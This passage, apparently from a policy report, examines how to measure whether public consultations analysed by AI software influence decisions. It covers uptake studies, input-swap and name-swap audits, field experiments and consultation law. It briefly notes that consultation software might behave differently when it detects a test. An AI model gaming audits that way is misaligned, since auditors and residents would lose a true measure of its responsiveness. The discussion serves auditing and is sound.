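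*DOCKET* goes further and looks for commenters' own words in final rules. Its software extracts individual claims from comments and pairs them with requirements on the same subject. A language model then classifies each requirement that the agency modified or added by whether it adopts the comment's wording, reflects its substance in other words, only covers the same topic, or contradicts it.

| | Wording taken up | Substance reflected in other words |
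|---|---|---|
| Comments matched to modified requirements | 11% | 12% |
| Comments matched to new requirements | 26% | 32% |

In a blind check, human reviewers confirmed 80% of the cases that the model had labeled as wording taken up.

These percentages cover only comments about requirements that changed or were new, so they do not mean that between a tenth and a quarter of all comments succeed. In the rulemakings that *DOCKET* compared, agencies kept 80,246 proposed requirements as they were and modified only 12,466. The table leaves out comments that asked for changes to the 80,246, all of which failed. It also leaves out comments about the 70,279 requirements that agencies dropped, and some of those comments may have succeeded completely.

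The dataset suggests that agencies' replies are a fair guide to what they did. When an agency said it agreed with a comment, the rule included the comment's wording 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when it said it disagreed. But agencies expressed full agreement with only 25% of the comments they responded to and partial agreement with 11%. Fan and Yao cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found no responsive change in the text for about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments.

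Shared wording is stronger evidence than a shared topic. If the hospital workers had asked for a bus "30 minutes after the last shift" and that phrase appeared in the final timetable but not in the draft, coincidence would be unlikely. The phrase could still have reached the city another way, such as through a private meeting with the hospital's managers. And if residents and officials start writing with the same language model, shared phrases may become weaker evidence, because the model could produce the same phrase for both.

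### Whose comments lead to changes

An average uptake figure can hide large differences between groups. A 2006 study by Jason and Susan Yackee, which Fan and Yao cite, found that businesses were the only commenters who influenced the content of final rules. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* found, in a random sample of 182 hand-coded rulemakings, that tribal governments and community groups from the places most affected by pollution were among the organizations least likely to get the policy changes they wanted.

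Such comparisons depend on what counts as one success. If an advocacy group collects 10,000 copies of the same letter and the agency agrees, counting letters would give 10,000 successes. *Policy Influence*, a chapter of the same work, avoids this by grouping commenters into coalitions and recording whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. This method would treat the 40 hospital workers as one coalition with one request, whether they sent 40 letters or a single petition.

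In Fan and Yao's own comparison, organizations made up the majority of commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed requirements that the EPA only edited, but on 57% of those it changed in substance. This doesn't show that the EPA favored individuals, because the official data leave out organizations' names and the researchers had to guess from comment titles whether an organization or a person had sent each one. Under a stricter way of guessing, organizations were the majority on only four of 111 requirements, too few for a comparison. The pattern also became uncertain within individual rules.

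They conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, because some groups are better able to find the requirements that affect them and write about them in terms the agency can use. That is plausible, given that commenters addressed so few requirements. But an uncertain result within rules can't establish that agencies treat everyone's comments alike. Unequal ability to comment and unequal treatment could both contribute to the inequality.

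The first kind of inequality would be easy to overlook in a city consultation. A bus company's lawyer might propose an amendment to paragraph 14 of the plan, while a night-shift cleaner might write that she is worried about getting home. A researcher who counts only explicit proposals would include the lawyer's comment but miss the cleaner's.

### High uptake without influence

Uptake measures how much of what people proposed ended up in the decision. It measures their influence only if those things wouldn't have happened anyway. What a researcher really wants to know is

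added uptake = uptake − uptake that would have occurred without the consultation

If five of the city's seven successes in the example were already in the staff's internal plans, the added uptake would be 20%, not 70%. But nobody can observe the second term directly. Font and colleagues think many of the successful Spanish proposals would have gone ahead without any participation, and their finding about official support makes this likely, but they couldn't put a number on it. Internal drafts can help estimate the second term, as can a comparison with parts of a plan that nobody commented on. The EPA's 52% revision rate shows how large the term might be.

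Uptake also rises when people ask for less. Shapiro found that comments asking an agency only to clarify its language led to changes more than half the time, while comments on substance did so significantly less often. A city that wanted higher uptake could have its AI interviewer steer people toward requests the city was happy to grant, such as the color of the new bus shelters. If the city paid its software vendor according to uptake, uptake would become another proxy objective, and the vendor could raise it without affecting the closure.

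Weighting the proposals makes this harder, but it can make a staged concession look even better. Suppose the city also pretends it plans to close a second route, then keeps the route after residents object. This adds an eleventh proposal, with a weight of 10, which counts as adopted. Unweighted uptake rises only from 70% to 73%, but weighted uptake rises from 23% to 40%, even though the city runs the same buses as before.

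Agencies drop much of what they propose. Leahey suggests that they propose more requirements than they will keep and then remove some. The extra requirements could be padding, included only to be dropped later, or the agency could have had honest second thoughts or responded to good objections. Comparing published texts can't distinguish these explanations. To detect padding, the researcher needs a baseline that the city couldn't adjust to make the consultation look influential, such as early internal papers or a provisional decision sealed before the consultation opened.

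Low uptake can also mislead, because people may have influenced the plan before the first draft. A careful city might talk to the hospital before writing anything, learn about the midnight shifts, and include the late buses in its first draft. The hospital workers would then have nothing left to ask for, and comparing the draft with the final plan would show no change. Businesses that lobby an agency before it proposes a rule benefit because this comparison misses their influence too. Tracing either kind of influence requires records of who met the officials while they were still deciding what to propose.

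## Testing responsiveness by changing what the public says

When software reads the submissions and recommends a decision, an auditor can change the submissions and run the software again. This helps estimate what the city would have done if residents had said something else, which uptake can't show.

Changing what the public says tests whether different input would have led to a different output. Comparing decisions with public opinion doesn't test this, because the two can match by chance. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, but a legislator who tossed a coin would match the majority about half the time.

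### The input-swap test

The input-swap test reruns a consultation process on altered submissions to see whether its output changes. This proposed test combines methods researchers have used on AI summaries and recommendations. None of the studies described here applied it to a whole public consultation.

In the bus consultation, 600 of the 1,000 submissions oppose the closure. The auditor keeps 200 of these and replaces the other 400 with submissions that support the closure, so opposition falls from 60% to 20%. The replacements should match the originals in length, style and detail, or the software may react to those differences rather than to the drop in opposition. A language model would tend to leave out personal experience, as *DOCKET* found, so people should write or at least revise the replacements.

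The auditor then runs the software 20 times on each set, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The model, instructions and planning documents stay the same in every run.

The timing of the runs also matters. In an experiment described in *Audit Without Verification* (2026), the researchers first ran their two conditions two days apart, so a change to the model in between could have explained the results. They collected the data again, alternating between the conditions. A city should also test the exact instructions it will use, because in the same experiment, deleting a single clause from the instructions cut the rate at which an AI auditor followed other AI agents' wrong suggestions from 94.4% to 3.4%.

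To calculate the effect, let D be the share of pairs of runs that give different recommendations:

effect = D(real, altered) − ½ × [D(real, real) + D(altered, altered)]

D(real, altered) compares every run on the real submissions with every run on the altered ones. The part in brackets compares runs on identical submissions, which shows how often the software disagrees with itself. Suppose two systems produce these results:

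| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that recommend amending the plan, real submissions | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Runs that recommend amending the plan, altered submissions | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Difference in share | 5 points | 70 points |
| Disagreement between real and altered runs | 50% | 74% |
| Disagreement between identical reruns | 52% | 26% |
| Effect after subtracting identical reruns | −2 points | 48 points |

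The effect of changing the submissions on System A's recommendations was indistinguishable from noise. System A recommended an amendment in 11 of 20 runs on one set of submissions and 10 of 20 on the other, the most even split possible for 21 recommendations. Two runs on different submissions disagreed no more often than two runs on the same submissions.

System B's effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the submissions made no difference to it, a gap as wide as 18 to 4 would occur about once in 60,000 tests.

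The difference in share is easier to explain to the public and shows the direction of the effect. The subtraction is more useful when the software produces a summary instead of a recommendation, because D can then be any measure of how much two texts differ.

Twenty runs are too few to prove that system A ignores residents. The 95% confidence interval for its 5-point difference runs from about −26 to +36 points, so the true effect could be substantial. The auditor would need about 400 runs on each set to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. That may be affordable. The UK's water review paid £240 to sort 50,000 responses, and at that rate 800 runs of 1,000 submissions each would cost about £3,800. Repeating any stage where officials check the software's work, as they do with Consult's themes, would cost more. An auditor might test only the automated stages, or repeat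 the human checks a few times with separate teams.

System B isn't necessarily better, either. The swap changed how many people objected, but the remaining 200 objections may contain every argument in the original 600. Software that weighed arguments properly could therefore give much the same answer both times, while system B might only be counting objections. To find out, the auditor has to vary the arguments as well as the number of people making them.

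### Inserting a decisive fact

For this variant, the auditor prepares two versions of the submissions. The 40 hospital workers say their shifts end at 6 p.m. in the first and at midnight in the second. The number of objectors and the tone of their letters stay the same, but only the midnight version gives the city a reason to keep the late buses. If the software uses the evidence, it should be much more likely to recommend keeping the buses when given that version, and its stated reasons should mention the shifts.

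*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) uses a similar edit to check whether a summary includes a particular fact. In one example, the method changes the share of primary schools that performed well in the source from nearly three quarters to two thirds. It then measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary falls, given the altered source. The probability should change more if the summary contains the fact. The edit has to change the meaning but keep the form, and the new sentence has to be plausible.

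This method could help an auditor find where an argument disappeared. If the city's list of themes reflects the midnight shifts but the report to the council doesn't, the argument disappeared between the two. The method can't show whether different evidence would have produced a different summary, because it doesn't rerun the summarizer.

### Removing a group

Next, the auditor removes all 40 hospital workers' submissions at once and checks whether the recommendation or its reasons change. Removing them one at a time would be misleading. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, explain why, using the example of two documents that contain the same valuable information. Removing either one hardly changes the summary, because the other still supplies the information. Both documents therefore seem worthless, even though removing both would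 lose the information.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan's solution uses the Shapley value, which averages what a document adds to every possible combination of the others. Eight documents require 255 summaries, and the number roughly doubles with each extra document, so the calculation is impossible for 1,000 submissions. They therefore group similar documents and treat each group as a single document. If an auditor sorted the bus submissions into ten groups, the calculation would require 1,023 summaries.

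The method was tested on summaries of Amazon product reviews. Dividing credit equally among the reviews instead gave values that were wrong by more than 150% on average. A city that told residents every submission had counted equally would probably be wrong too.

The auditor also needs to know how much the output changes when 40 randomly chosen people are left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* made a similar comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries represented people with unusual opinions about 0.03 to 0.04 less well than others. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size did not explain the gap.

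An auditor can't find unusual opinions just by asking people whether theirs is unusual. In the same study, most people who believed they held a minority view did not write texts that stood out. One participant used AI to help ferment kombucha, which was unusual, but didn't claim to be in a minority. The night-shift workers may likewise assume that the city often hears about midnight buses.

### Duplicating submissions

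The auditor can also copy existing submissions, for example by pasting one resident's objection 200 times under the same name. The city learns nothing new from the copies, so the recommendation should barely change. If it changes a lot, anyone willing to send fake submissions could influence it.

Copies submitted under the same name differ from the same text signed by 40 workers, because the workers' letters show the city how many people need the bus. Software that treated their letters as one person's would lose that information.

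Changing a writer's name or status should also make little difference. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) swaps details such as "James Smith" for "Jamal Washington," or a Harvard study for one from a community college. In one example, a language model given the same figures about a company advised buying the shares when the analysis was attributed to JP Morgan's top analyst, but holding them when it was attributed to a small investor's blog.

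*Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a similar audit of AI peer review. The researchers varied the apparent gender, race and institution of a paper's author across 402,500 responses, including 2,500 in which the author's identity was hidden. An auditor could do the same with the bus submissions by putting a surgeon's signature on a cleaner's letter. Software that reacts strongly to the signature may do well on the main swap test and still treat residents unfairly.

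### What tests of summaries and arguments have found

The closest precedent for the input-swap test is an experiment with film reviews in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023). Researchers had language models summarize what critics thought of a film. They then deleted between 10% and 100% of either the positive or the negative reviews and checked whether the tone of the summary changed to match. The tone generally changed too little.

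GPT-4's results show why checking a summary for accuracy isn't enough. When it had all the reviews, the tone of its summaries correlated with the critics' overall scores at 0.900, compared with 0.836 for summaries written by people. When reviews were missing, the tone of its summaries correlated with the tone of the reviews it received at 0.677. The researchers suggest models may have memorized the original summaries during training, though they couldn't confirm this.

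Consultation software could have the same weakness. A model trained on thousands of articles about bus closures could write a fair account of what residents usually say without using the submissions it was given. The account might still match those submissions well, so testers would find the problem only by altering them.

These were 2023 models, and later ones may have improved. In the same study, shuffling the reviews also changed the tone of many summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 newer models. Its introduction lists order bias among their weaknesses, but its detailed analysis found no meaningful effect of order. An auditor can avoid relying on either result by shuffling the submissions before every run.

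Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested recommendations more directly in *MillStone*. They asked nine leading models of the time to take sides on 107 controversial issues after reading different mixes of arguments. A model might see no arguments, arguments for only one side, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each. The researchers counted a model as responsive if its answers changed with the mix.

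The models changed their answers on most issues, but in 38.6% of model-issue combinations, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it was given any arguments. For every model that took the full test, there were some issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't change its answers. The answers of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, became more favorable to banning TikTok after it was given only arguments against a ban.

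A model that responds to arguments about school uniforms may therefore have a fixed view on bus subsidies, so the city has to test the software on the question it is asking the public. Triedman and Shmatikov also warn against treating a more open-minded model as a better one, because if a trusted source can easily change a model's answer, so can anyone who controls that source.

### The responsiveness gap

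An auditor can calculate the responsiveness gap by subtraction:

responsiveness gap = believed influence − measured influence

The effect residents think their input had must be measured in the same units as its actual effect. The usual survey statement, "I felt that my input was valuable," gives a score that can't be subtracted from a percentage. Instead, the city could ask residents to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the software was to recommend amending the plan. It could then ask how likely that would have been if only 20% of people had objected. If the average answers are 75 and 35, residents believe the additional objections raised the chance of that recommendation by 40 percentage points.

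| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed influence | 40 points | 40 points |
| Measured influence | 5 points | 70 points |
| Responsiveness gap | 35 points | −30 points |

The survey results are the same for both systems, but residents overestimate their influence on system A and underestimate it on system B. Twenty runs measure system A's effect so imprecisely that the true gap between felt and actual influence on that system could be anywhere from about 4 to 66 points.

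Influence on a recommendation isn't the same as influence on the decision. Suppose the council amends 60% of plans when the software recommends it and 50% when it doesn't. If the recommendation causes that difference, and if submissions reach the council only through the software, then

influence on decision = influence on recommendation × (0.60 − 0.50)

System B's 70 points shrink to 7, so residents who believed their objections had added 40 points to the chance of the council changing its mind would be overestimating their influence after all.

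Surveying residents and testing software are both established methods, but combining them in this way is a proposal. The combination would quantify the comparison MacCoun called for between people's beliefs and the facts.

A single consultation can't show whether people generally judge their influence well. To find out, an auditor would run the test on many consultations and group them by how much influence people believed they had. If those beliefs are well calibrated, the consultations where people believed they had about 40 points of influence should have an average measured influence of about 40 points.

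The average gap between believed and measured influence can hide people's misjudgments. Suppose half of all consultations have a measured influence of 70 points and the other half have none, while people everywhere believe they had 35. The average gap is zero, yet people can't tell which cities are listening. Sorting the consultations by belief wouldn't help because the beliefs don't vary, so the auditor should also sort them by measured influence and look at the gap in each group.

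Testing many consultations also reduces the noise. With 20 runs per set, the margin of error is about 31 points either way for one consultation like system A's, but about 5 points for the average of 40 such consultations. The auditor should choose the consultations at random, because cities would tend to volunteer the ones they were proud of.

The gap measures whether residents judge their influence accurately, not how much influence they have. A city that ignores everyone and says so could have a gap of zero, because residents would correctly believe they had no influence. A city should therefore publish the gap together with the measured influence.

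### Sealed provisional decisions

An auditor can ask each councillor for a sealed provisional decision before they read the public's objections. Each councillor writes down how they would vote, how certain they are and why, and an independent office keeps the answers sealed until after the final vote. The auditor needs this record because councillors can't forget objections they have read, so the council's decision can't be rerun.

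Certainty is worth recording because submissions can influence councillors without changing their votes. A councillor who goes from 95% to 60% sure about closing the route may still vote to close it. The written reasons can also show influence. If nobody mentioned night shifts before the consultation and several councillors cite them afterwards, the submissions are a likely source.

Councillors can also change their minds for other reasons. For example, fuel prices might fall during a three-month consultation, or the state might offer a grant. The auditor can reduce this problem by collecting a second set of sealed answers just before the councillors receive the submissions. Any change between the two sets has some other cause, such as news or private lobbying, while a change after the second set is more likely to come from what residents wrote.

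Sealed decisions of this kind are also a proposal, and using them might affect the responsiveness they are meant to measure. People who write down a firm view may become more attached to it, even if nobody else has seen it. A city that consults often could test for this by sealing provisional decisions in a random half of its consultations. If councils changed their plans less often in that half, sealing would be a likely cause.

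### Randomizing what officials learn

Researchers can also compare officials who receive the public's views with officials who don't. The best-known experiment of this kind is by Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* In 2008 they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the state legislature, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

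Because the researchers chose the legislators at random, the information itself probably caused the difference. But the information came from a survey rather than a consultation, and it told legislators how many people held each opinion. The experiment is therefore better evidence that politicians respond to numbers than that they respond to arguments.

Legislators also talk to each other, so some who didn't receive the results may have heard about them. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2014) reanalyzed the experiment to allow for this and estimated that its total effect was about twice as large as first reported. In 2016, Coppock corrected a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close to one another in ideology. The corrected analysis no longer provided enough evidence that secondhand information had changed anyone's behavior.

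Later experiments have been less encouraging. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 US legislators data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened the data in one experiment and 2.3% in another, and those who did were no more accurate about what their constituents thought. So a city that emails its consultation report to every councillor can't assume they read it or learned from it.

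An experiment in Pakistan tested something much closer to a consultation. In *Press 1 for Roads*, Golden, Gulzar and Sonnet (2025) worked with 40 provincial politicians who had volunteered. Half of them, chosen at random, could record questions for their constituents, who answered by pressing keys on their phones. The study enrolled 14,400 households, and of the people it tried to call with questions, 17.3% answered at least one. The politicians received reports on the answers and could record a second call in response.

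The politicians didn't visit the areas they had called any more often than similar areas nearby. The calls changed citizens' opinions of their politician, their political participation and their view of accountability by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. Even people who got a second call explaining what the politician had learned and would do about it showed no clear change.

This surprised the politicians, the researchers and the 400 people asked to forecast the results. Golden and colleagues conclude that the politicians lacked the money and administrative support to act on what they heard. That is plausible, but features of the study may also have contributed. Sixteen of the 20 politicians asked the same general question, which the researchers' staff had suggested. The study also compared visits between areas within the same constituency, so it would not have detected a politician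 who learned that people wanted better roads and improved them throughout the constituency.

Expert information doesn't reliably change decisions either. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments in two US state legislatures in which lobbyists gave legislators policy expertise. None found an effect. Two other experiments by Zelizer randomized which bills a bipartisan group of legislators discussed. According to a replication report by Lee, Whiting and colleagues, discussion led more legislators to sponsor a bill but didn't affect whether it passed or received more amendments. Counting only sponsors would therefore have overstated the discussions' influence.

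A city could run such an experiment and still give every councillor the consultation report before the real vote. In a council of 30, for example, a random half would receive the report on Monday, and all 30 would submit sealed provisional votes on Friday. The other half would then receive the report, and everyone would have another week before the real vote. The difference between the two halves' provisional votes estimates the report's effect.

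With 15 councillors in each half, the margin of error would be about 36 points either way for one decision, but about 8 points over 20 decisions. Councillors would probably discuss the report during the week, which would make its effect look smaller. The experiment also measures the effect of the report, not of the submissions. If the report lists the hospital workers under "accessibility concerns," neither half will learn about the midnight shifts.

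### How each measure could be gamed

Any of these measures could become another proxy objective if a city or its vendor had something to gain from a good result.

| Measure | Where it comes from | How to game it | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-swap test | Proposal based on tests of AI summaries | Tune the software to react to headcounts, or to recommend trivial amendments | Have an outsider write the altered submissions and record what each amendment would do |
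| Inserting a decisive fact | Proposal; *COVERAGE-TRACE* makes similar edits | Tune the software to accept anything that sounds decisive | Also insert a false claim that the city's records disprove |
| Removing a group | Ye and Yoganarasimhan's work on valuing documents | Merge an ignored group with an influential one | Define the groups before running the software |
| Duplicating submissions | Proposal | Ignore all submissions, or throw out any that look alike | Never use this test alone |
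| Responsiveness gap | Proposal combining surveys and swap tests | Tell people to expect no influence | Publish the measured influence too |
| Sealed provisional decisions | Proposal | Seal a harsher plan than intended | Check internal papers from before the sealing |
| Randomizing what officials learn | Published field experiments | Test only decisions that officials don't mind changing | Let an outsider choose the decisions |

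Software might also behave differently if it detects a test. The auditor should therefore send altered submissions through the city's live system, in the same format and under the same instructions as in an ordinary consultation. The auditor should also avoid reusing old test sets, because a vendor could train its software on them.

Councillors could still stage a concession by sealing a harsher plan than they intend to adopt. But they would have to coordinate the lie in advance and keep their emails and draft budgets consistent with it, which is harder than announcing a false proposal. It would be harder still if staff also sealed their own forecasts of the decision.

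The simplest way to game the input-swap test is to run it honestly and then ignore the system's recommendations. A city could buy system B, truthfully announce that residents' views change its recommendations by 70 points, and then have the council close the route exactly as drafted.

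## Rules and designs that tie consultation to influence

A council may be breaking the law if it buys software that responds to public submissions and then ignores both the submissions and the software's recommendations. Courts in the UK and the US already require public bodies to consider what consultees tell them, and the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, requires the same of most European countries. These duties predate software that can read or answer submissions, so it is often unclear whether an AI-run consultation satisfies them.

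### The UK's Gunning principles

The leading British ruling is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), about a council's local tax scheme. The judges approved four principles named after a 1985 case, *Gunning*. According to Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), a body must consult while responses can still influence the outcome. It must also give enough reasons for its proposal to let people respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously consider their responses when it decides.

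Lord Wilson explained in *Moseley* that fair consultation spares people a sense of injustice and should also lead to better decisions because the decision-maker receives all the relevant information and tests it properly. An AI interviewer could relieve the sense of injustice without passing any information to the decision-maker.

A body can consult at a formative stage even if it already has a plan. In the High Court's *Transport Action Network Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2025), the judge accepted that a minister may hold strong views before consulting, as long as they haven't already decided. Under an earlier judgment she quoted, the test is whether the body was willing to reconsider if consultees made a good enough case. That is close to a test of responsiveness, but courts have to judge it from emails, reports and minutes, and they intervene only if something has gone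 "clearly and radically wrong." If the bus route were in England, the draft staff wrote before the consultation opened wouldn't by itself make the closure unlawful.

Under the same judgment, conscientious consideration doesn't require a body to follow the majority or respond to every detail, but there should be evidence that it considered the important points. The campaign group that brought the case claimed that the government's policy on major roads had ignored its argument for moving journeys from cars to other kinds of transport. The group lost, and the judge held that general transport policy was outside the scope of the consultation and that the government's traffic forecasts had taken account of the argument anyway. The department had chosen not to model any policies designed to reduce demand. The body that set the scope and commissioned the forecasts therefore largely determined which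 arguments it had to address.

Residents in south London did better in the High Court in *West Dulwich Action Group v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), a case about a scheme to limit through-traffic. They complained that the council had printed the code for responding online on an envelope that people would throw away, and that its officers had all gone to lunch at once during a public event. They also said that the online questions covered how to carry out the scheme but not whether to go ahead with it. The judge agreed that the council could have run the consultation better but did not find the process unlawful.

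The residents won because of a 53-page presentation they had given officers, which contained new information, including accident data. Local Government Lawyer reports that officers shared it with colleagues, but none of those colleagues wrote the report recommending the scheme, and the report didn't mention the presentation. The judge called this "a serious failing." He didn't make the same objection to how the council handled an earlier letter, because the report had drawn 12 issues from it and responded to each. The court later ordered the council to remove the scheme immediately, and the council had to pay £35,000 toward legal costs, according to the BBC's *Lambeth LTN to be removed immediately, court rules*.

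Similarly, the city received the hospital workers' argument but left it out of the report that councillors read, although it would have mattered to their decision. The workers might still lose in court. Their 40 submissions were a small part of 1,000, whereas the Lambeth group had met officers and given them a substantial document. The workers would have to persuade a judge that no reasonable council would have overlooked the midnight shifts. They would also have to find out that the council had overlooked the shifts, and a warm personal letter would make that less likely.

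### British guidance on AI

Neither judgment concerned AI, and in its record for Consult, DSIT treated whether a body can meet its duty by having software read responses as an open question. The issue came up in 2025, when the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, received more than 50,000 responses to a consultation on guidance about single-sex services. Good Law Project's *The EHRC is ignoring trans voices* (2025) published a leaked message about the analysis. According to the message, the approach might miss "insightful but singly /infrequently made points", but acting on 50,000 individual points would be impractical.

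Good Law Project, which campaigned against the guidance and helped more than 2,500 people respond, claimed that officials planned not to read half the responses. The regulator confirmed only "supervised use of AI alongside our expert legal assessment," according to Wareham's *EHRC confirms AI used for consultation about segregating Trans+ people*. A separate challenge by the civil liberties group Liberty failed, but it concerned whether six weeks was long enough to respond, according to Linklaters' *The latest on consultation duties*. The regulator was right that it didn't have to act on every point, but a body that knows its method misses points few people raise would struggle to show that it had considered an important one.

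In *AI in consultation analysis*, the Consultation Institute argues that conscientious consideration hasn't taken place if an AI summary misrepresents or omits what consultees said. It advises public bodies to treat AI analysis as a first draft, check it against the submissions, handle coordinated AI-written responses separately, and record how they checked the results. For campaign letters, it recommends counting every copy but analyzing the shared text once. The institute sells training and quality checks, so it benefits when public bodies worry about legal risk, but the Lambeth ruling supports its concern about omissions.

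Public bodies may also have a duty to check the software they use. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, the UK's highest court held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that when AI materially influences a decision, officials should also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. A council that uses software to list themes might then have to ask how often it misses a rare argument, which an average F1 score wouldn't reveal. But courts generally let public bodies decide how much to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. No court has yet adopted Huq's proposal.

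### The US duty to answer comments

US agencies must respond to significant comments, but officials don't have to read every comment themselves. Agencies often hire contractors to read and summarize them, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. But a federal appeals court has said that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments by relying on "severely skewed staff summaries." Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency could breach that duty by approving an AI's analysis without independently reviewing the comments. They mention a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, that allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment, which would come to ten seconds for the city's 1,000 submissions.

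Some current tools record people's positions but not their arguments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to label each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. These labels may help staff sort comments, but staff can't answer an argument if all they know is that the commenter opposes the rule. Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* describes a planned EPA tool that would pick out "substantive material." This is closer to what the duty requires, but a comment the tool wrongly skipped might never get an answer.

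An agency could also answer every comment without considering any. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines a housing department that uses AI to write detailed, individual replies. The process would look more responsive than usual to the public, though perhaps nobody had read even the best comments in full. Officials could even tell the software to "rebut and reject all critical comments." A junior employee given that task might develop doubts while writing, but software is less likely to object. In early 2025, poorly written replies might still have revealed what the agency was doing. When a researcher asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft a final transport rule, it gave empty answers or skipped comments, according to AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025). Newer models write much more convincing replies.

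An instruction like that could, however, become evidence in court that an official has an "unalterably closed mind," which can disqualify the official under US law. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has proved this, but prompts might make it easier to prove. Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 ruling on more than 1,400 canceled humanities grants. DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether the grants related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and adopted its answers. The court held that the classifications were the government's own, because its staff had chosen the tool and written the question. The case was about free speech and equal protection and did not involve public comments, but an agency that tells software to reject all criticism would have similar difficulty blaming the software for the replies.

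Checking an AI summary may be the hardest part. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher warns that staff may have to repeat the whole review to be sure nothing is missing, and that AI may be unsuitable if they can't check it any other way. He suggests running the software on comments from past rules and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking whether it finds comments that staff have independently judged significant. These tests would show how reliable the tool usually is, but they could fail to reveal that it had missed a rare argument in the current consultation.

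### Due account under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention gives people in 48 countries and other parties, including the EU, rights to environmental information, participation and access to justice. Article 6 covers permits for projects such as motorways and power stations. It requires authorities to take "due account" of the outcome of public participation and to publish their decision with reasons. Participation must also come early, when all options are open. The European Environmental Bureau's guide to the treaty committee's case law (EEB, 2026) has a section on consultations held after construction had started or finished.

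The treaty doesn't specify who or what must read the comments. But an authority will struggle to show that it took due account of the public's arguments if it can't trace them in its reasoning, and AI-written letters sent after the decision won't help. A bus closure alone would probably fall outside Article 6, though a citywide transport plan might come under the treaty's separate rules for environmental plans.

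Enforcement is weak. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* reports that the compliance committee has found the EU in breach on participation or access to justice five times. In late 2025 the UK refused to endorse a decision requiring it to comply, according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. A national court that could cancel the closure would be more useful to the hospital workers.

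### Comparing designs

Courts usually become involved only after a decision, and only if someone can afford to sue. A city could build stronger links between submissions and decisions into the consultation itself.

| Design | What it prevents | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in advance what can change | False hopes | Anger or low turnout if little is open | The city rules the main objection out of scope |
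| Answer each main argument | Replies that avoid the point | Staff time to check facts | Software writes the answers after the decision |
| Publish a log from submissions to changes | Arguments vanishing unnoticed | Work, and risks to privacy | The log credits consultees with changes already planned |
| Bind the council or force a vote | Shelving the results | Less freedom for elected councillors | The mandate covers only minor issues |
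| Commission an independent audit | Hidden losses in the software | Fees and access to internal files | The auditor checks the software but not the council |
| Keep satisfaction scores out of training | Systems that learn to please | Less feedback on bad interviews | Scores influence which vendor the city chooses |

**Stating what can change.** The city could announce that it must save a certain sum on the route but hasn't decided which hours to cut. It could also say what evidence would change the plan. For example, it could promise to keep the late buses if at least 30 people have no other way home. The hospital workers would then know what evidence to send, and anyone could check whether the city kept its word. If the city has already decided everything, it should say so.

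A city could abuse this design by declaring only trivial matters open. To prevent this, an independent person could review the scope before the consultation starts, and residents could have a week to object to it. The delay would be a much smaller problem than discovering at the end that the questions had excluded the main argument.

The city can answer each distinct argument once instead of investigating 1,000 submissions separately. If the submissions contain 30 distinct arguments and each takes half a day to check and answer, the work takes 15 working days. Staff should publish the list of arguments early enough for residents to point out omissions, and give councillors the answers before they vote. Software could draft the list, but a named official should confirm the facts behind each answer. Even then, a body that expects lawsuits may write its answers mainly to survive litigation.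 *Notice & Comment* reports that US agencies do this.

**Publishing a log.** Many public bodies publish "you said, we did" reports that match requests with actions. Software can write one from just the submissions and the final plan by finding a request that resembles each decision. It can do this without checking whether the request caused the decision, so the list can be impressive even when the plan never changed. Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* points out that producing a convincing record once required sustained contact with the material. Even an organization acting in good faith can now produce one without that contact.

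In the British roads case, a change made after consultation mattered less than it appeared to. The government's draft had dropped a test for refusing projects whose emissions would make it materially harder to meet carbon budgets. After the consultation, the government restored the test and listed this among its amendments in response to comments. The campaigners argued that the change was big enough to require a new consultation. The department replied that the change wasn't material, and the judge agreed that its effect on decisions "would be no different." A "you said, we did" report could truthfully include the change, although the court found that it had only clarified the policy.

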